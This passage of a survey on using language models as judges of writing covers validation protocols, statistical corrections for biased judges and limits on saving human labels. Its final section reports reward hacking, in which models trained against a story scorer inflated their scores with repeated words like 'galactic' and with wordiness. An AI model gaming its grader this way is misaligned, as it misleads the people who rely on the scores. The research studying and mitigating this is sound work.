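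When discussing cost, Chehbouni and colleagues compare judges with Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which researchers welcomed as a cheap, scalable source of human ratings before serious problems with its data quality and the treatment of its workers became clear. The comparison is a warning, not evidence that judges will follow the same course. The paper relies on a selective reading of well-known work rather than a systematic count.

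The survey by Yang and colleagues provides such a count, which supports the claim that researchers have adopted automatic judges faster than they have validated them. It does not show that the unchecked judges were wrong. Some researchers may have relied on an earlier test of the same judge, which Yang and colleagues accept if a public benchmark covers the quality in question. *LLJ Cards* is stricter and warns against assuming that a judge validated in one setting is valid in another. Llama's fall from 5th to 20th supports the stricter view when the new task differs much from the old one.

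### Protocols, cards and test tools

Researchers have proposed several remedies, which would catch different problems. A judge that Tutone and colleagues built with Llama 3.3 70B is a useful test case. It gave all 100 machine-written stories a 5 for creativity.

The validation protocol by Norman and colleagues has five steps. Researchers report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside raw agreement, show the judge each pair in both orders, and repeat the test at least three times. They use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, they also check that position bias is below 10 points before calling the judge reliable.

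Llama passes that last step on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.954 and a bias of 5.7 points. The protocol sets no minimum kappa, and a researcher could complete it without testing the judge on any stories. Position bias also doesn't apply to a judge that reads one story at a time. The protocol works well for chatbot comparisons but would probably not have revealed the row of fives.

The eleven-point checklist by Rao and Callison-Burch would have made the problem obvious, because it covers judges that always give the same output. Following it takes almost no extra work, since anyone who has validated a judge already has the counts it requires. It does not help a researcher decide which human ratings to collect.

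*LLJ Cards* starts much earlier, and its five cards contain 45 questions about the setting, the criteria, the pilot study, the finished judge and the evaluation of the results. Some concern the purpose of the measurement, such as whose values the criteria reflect and whether anyone should measure the quality at all. The guide also recommends a pilot on both random and difficult cases, which would probably have exposed the fives before the judge had scored every story. But a researcher can fill in every card and still have a poor judge, and the paper does not test whether the cards lead to better judges.

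The multilingual survey recommends checking the judge in every language where it will be used, keeping some human evaluation, and using an older metric where it works equally well. It also distinguishes knowledge of a language from knowledge of a culture. A judge might process Italian without error and still fail to detect what makes a story stale to an Italian reader. The advice is hardest to follow in the languages where it matters most, because qualified raters are scarce for many of them.

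*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from RAND, an American research institute, that generates tests for any combination of model and scoring instructions, including cases where ambiguous content might lead to unreliable grades. The tool's developers argue that simple judges often do as well as complicated ones, so making them reliable matters more than making them elaborate. Automation makes it practical to repeat the tests whenever the model or prompt changes, but someone still has to decide which changes to a story should change its score.

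None of these remedies sets a level of agreement that is good enough for every purpose. *LLJ Cards* leaves that to the user and calls only for researchers to state why they stopped refining the judge. Some mistakes are acceptable in a judge that helps a writer choose between drafts but not in one that decides which stories children may read, so a fixed threshold, though simpler, would not suit both.

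## Can a small human-labelled sample correct an unreliable metric?

A few hundred human labels can remove much of a metric's bias from an average, such as the share of a model's responses that are harmful. They do not make the metric better at judging a single text, and combining them with the metric usually saves only a modest amount of human work.

Collecting more scores from a biased metric does not remove the bias. If a judge scores every story one point too high, the average for a million stories will be just as wrong as the average for 100, although it will look far more precise. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested five judges on 23 pairs of systems where people clearly preferred one system. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reliably picked the system people preferred on 22 of the pairs, with only 25 verdicts per pair. The other three judges failed to reliably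 pick it on 6, 8 and 16 pairs at every sample size tested.

People can measure an error like this by rating some of the same texts, and researchers can then subtract it from the average.

### Correcting a measured rate

A harm judge flags the harmful texts that it catches and the harmless texts that it gets wrong:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

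true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as judges.

The judge in the earlier example of rare harm flagged 5.85% of texts, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The formula recovers the true rate:

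(0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%

If the specificity were 94% instead, the result would be −0.0015 / 0.84, or about −0.2%, which is impossible. At 96% it would be 2.2%. An error of one percentage point in the specificity can therefore double the estimate or push it below zero, because most of what the judge flags is false alarms and the estimate depends on the small remainder left after subtracting them.

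Researchers have to estimate the specificity from labelled texts, so their margin of error should include that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the measured rate among n texts and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ harmless texts, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ harmful ones. With 10,000 judged texts and 100 labelled texts of each kind, the estimate in the example is 1% plus or minus about 5 points, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels, about 184 of the 200 labelled texts would be harmless, which would narrow the margin to about 3.7 points.

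Ignoring the judge would work better here. If people labelled 200 random texts and counted the harmful ones, the margin of error would be roughly 1.4 points.

The corrected judge can give a better estimate than the human labels alone when harm is common and the judge is accurate. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and an unlimited supply of texts to score. Sensitivity and specificity must both be at least 85%, even if half the texts are harmful. At 90%, the judge helps only if the true rate of harm is between 17% and 83%. If the true rate is 1%, both would have to be about 99%.

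None of the seven automatic judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

On Chatbot Arena, raw verdicts from GPT-4.1-mini gave biased win rates for all six chatbots tested, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

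### Prediction-powered inference

Stories usually get ratings instead of yes-or-no labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that works for averages of any kind and makes no assumption about how accurate the metric is. The metric scores every story, and people rate a random subset. For each story in the subset, the researcher subtracts the metric's score from the human rating. The average of these differences is added to the metric's average for the other stories:

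estimate = (average metric score of N unrated stories) + (average of human rating − metric score for n rated stories)

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 unrated stories an average creativity score of 4.4, and people rate five more:

| Story | Judge | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Average | 4.2 | 3.2 | −1.0 |

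The estimate is 4.4 − 1.0 = 3.4. The human ratings alone would give 3.2, but the judge scored these five stories slightly lower than the rest (4.2 against 4.4), so the method adds the 0.2 difference. In practice, five ratings are far too few. The stories that people rate must also be chosen at random, since the judge's errors on hand-picked stories may differ from its errors on the others.

The 95% confidence interval is

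estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the metric's scores / N)

Suppose people rate 100 stories, and the standard deviation is 1 for their ratings and 0.8 for the judge's scores. An estimate from the human ratings alone has a margin of error of 0.20. Adding the judge's scores reduces the margin to 0.17 if they correlate with the human ratings at 0.6, but increases it to 0.22 if the correlation is only 0.3.

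A later version avoids this by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average for unrated stories − judge's average for rated stories)

The best λ depends on how closely the two sets of scores vary together. Using it reduces the margins in the example to 0.16 and 0.19. With the best λ, the method is never less precise than human ratings alone, although researchers have to estimate λ, which adds some error in small samples.

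If a judge gives every story a 5, as Llama did with the machine-written stories, its average is 5 for both the stories people rated and the ones they didn't. The last term is then zero, and the estimate is just the average human rating. This removes the judge's bias completely, but it doesn't reduce the number of human ratings needed.

### How much labelling a judge can save

When there are many unrated texts, a metric saves a share of the human labels about equal to the square of its correlation with human ratings. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) use this relationship in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* to rank metrics for comparisons between systems. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of the labels, but 0.5 saves only 25%. The two creativity judges with estimated correlations of 0.35 and 0.38 would save about 12% and 14%.

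Because the correlation is squared, a metric that ranks texts backwards can also help. Perplexity, which had a correlation of −0.23 with readers' ratings of effectiveness, would reduce the number of human ratings needed by about 5%. Noise in the human ratings makes this reduction smaller. If their reliability is 0.5, even a perfect metric can at most halve the number needed.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many human labels a judge can save when evaluating the best models, where each response is either acceptable or not. If the judge is right no more often than the model gives an acceptable response, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels cannot exceed 0.5, and the judge can save at most half the labels. No other unbiased method that uses a random sample of labels can save more.

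An example shows why high agreement is not enough. A model gives 100 responses, of which 90 are acceptable, and a judge labels 90 of the 100 correctly:

| The judge's ten errors | Correlation | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects ten acceptable responses | 0.67 | 44% |
| Rejects five acceptable and accepts five unacceptable | 0.44 | 20% |
| Accepts all ten unacceptable responses | Undefined | None |

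Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on a multiple-choice test and on human comparisons of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no scores, the savings in labels exceeded half only when leading 2024 models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Today's judges are better, but so are the models they evaluate, and the limit depends on how good the judge is relative to the model it evaluates.

Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. They are harder to achieve when harmful texts are rare. The judge in the earlier example is right about 95% of texts, but 99% of the texts are harmless, so its correlation with human labels is only 0.36 and using it would save 13% of those labels.

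For stories, the reduction in the number of human labels needed depends on whose choices the researcher wants to estimate. The scorer trained by Fein and colleagues matched Reddit readers' preferences on 78% of pairs. When comparing two equally popular writers, that would mean a correlation of 0.56 and 31% fewer labels. On machine-written stories, excluding ties, the scorer matched individual readers only about 58% of the time, which would reduce the labels needed by less than 3%.

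### Comparing two models

Researchers often want to know the difference between two models' scores, and an uncorrected metric can give a precise but wrong estimate of it. Gao and colleagues used GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, to calculate 95% confidence intervals for the differences between systems on six sets of translations with human scores. The intervals were narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference. With the correction, nearly 95% did, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

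Testing both systems on the same inputs also helped. Using different inputs for each system more than doubled the variance of the corrected estimate in three of the datasets, and raised it by 11% to 33% in the others. For stories, using the same inputs means giving both models the same premises, so that neither does better just because its premises were easier.

To save labels, researchers may measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity on one model and reuse them for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was actually more accurate by 4.8 percentage points:

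| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rate correction, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rate correction, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates made the wrong result worse. The judge was far less accurate on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's. Its sensitivity and specificity for Gemma 3 added up to only 1.09, and random guessing would give 1. The correction divides by this sum minus 1, so it magnifies any mismatch in error rates when the sum is close to 1. Prediction-powered inference got the direction of the difference right, but its interval did not include the true difference.

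Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, the number of labels used to estimate them, and what kinds of uncertainty the intervals include. If the judge is poor or its accuracy differs between models, researchers should make weaker claims instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

### What a correction cannot fix

A corrected average does not show which texts the judge got wrong. In the example of rare harm, the formula gives a total of only about 100 harmful texts among the 10,000, but a publisher who wants to remove them still has to read all 585 flagged texts and would miss the ten harmful ones that the judge did not flag.

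A correction can also fail when the labelled texts differ from the main collection, and the two methods fail under different conditions. Basic prediction-powered inference needs the labelled and unlabelled texts to come from the same population. Suppose researchers instead label a set in which half the texts are harmful, and the judge flags 47.5% of the set, which is 2.5 points too low. Adding 2.5 points to the 5.85% it flagged in the main collection gives 8.35%, which is further from the true 1% than the uncorrected figure. The rate correction still works here, as Lee and colleagues emphasise, because it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same.

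A metric's error rates can also change with the kind of text. HarmBench's classifier became more lenient when chatbot replies were turned into stories, flagging 39% of the stories when half were harmful. Correcting that 39% using the classifier's sensitivity (88%) and specificity (78%) on the original replies gives 26%, which is even further from the true figure. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for different error rates on different kinds of output, but this still requires evidence about each kind.

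Subtracting a suspected bias without checking it can also backfire. If a judge favours long stories, a researcher might lower the scores of long ones, but this would penalise good stories if the better stories really are longer. In simulations for *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), this kind of correction began to do harm when the correlation between the suspect feature and true quality reached 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up.

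Statistical correction cannot determine whose ratings to use. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the corrected estimate of how often readers choose the machine's excerpts would be about 27% with labels from trained writers and about 57% with labels from general readers. Both estimates would be unbiased. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have already settled their disagreements by some fixed rule, so the choice of values has to be made before the correction is applied.

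### Choosing and training for a high score

A score becomes less informative when people use it to select texts, because a very high score usually reflects both good writing and an error in the text's favour. If a writer generates 64 drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one, its score will be about 2.3 standard deviations above average. If score and quality both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.35, the draft's expected quality is only 0.8 standard deviations above average, which is still an improvement but about a third as large as the gain in score.

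The metric is also worse at distinguishing between the selected texts. If the correlation is 0.6 across all drafts, it falls to about 0.3 among the top tenth. Some metrics give their highest scores to bad writing. The scrambled passage about the clock, for example, got the maximum on the Creativity Index. With such a metric, choosing the highest-scoring text from a large enough pool would lower the quality.

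Training can have a stronger effect than selection. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. After many rounds, any feature the scorer overrates can spread through the model's writing. The texts also become less like those researchers used to validate the scorer.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, measured this in creative writing. They trained a Qwen model for 200 steps on story prompts, using a scorer that Fein and colleagues built from Reddit readers' choices. The scorer's ratings kept rising, but the model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9, then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

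The study measured the decline with a benchmark score rather than human ratings, so it does not show how much readers' opinions fell. The decline is also probably a little exaggerated, because its starting point is the best of several measurements. But the word "galactic" clearly spread through the stories, and a scorer that rates one story at a time cannot detect a word repeated across them.

Baldo and colleagues then had a second language model read samples of the stories during training and write penalties for habits that the scorer seemed to reward. The model trained with these penalties finished at 60.5 on the benchmark, although the original scorer rated its stories lower than those of the model trained without them. Retraining the scorer was less successful. In a parallel experiment on counselling, they added about 15,000 examples of the bad habits to the scorer's training data, but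 the model learned mostly different ways to get high scores.

Other studies found that models became wordier. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained with a conventional scorer wrote responses 45% longer than those of a model trained with a different scorer and method, and included about seven times as much unnecessary explanation of its own work. *RLMR* (2025) reports that training on a writing score alone produced the highest scores, but much longer responses that followed instructions less well.

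Model judges can reward bad prose too. Christoph Heilig, an academic in Munich, gave OpenAI's GPT models increasingly far-fetched versions of a simple text, and the models consistently rated "nonsense" higher, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). A model trained to score well with such a judge could learn to write that way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes testing whether a model is trying to score well with its grader by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour changes.

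Human labels collected before training do not show how large the scorer's errors have become, because the trained model writes different texts. Researchers can still estimate the new average human rating by having people rate a fresh random sample of the trained model's stories. Each person should read several, because someone who reads only one cannot notice that they all contain the word "galactic".
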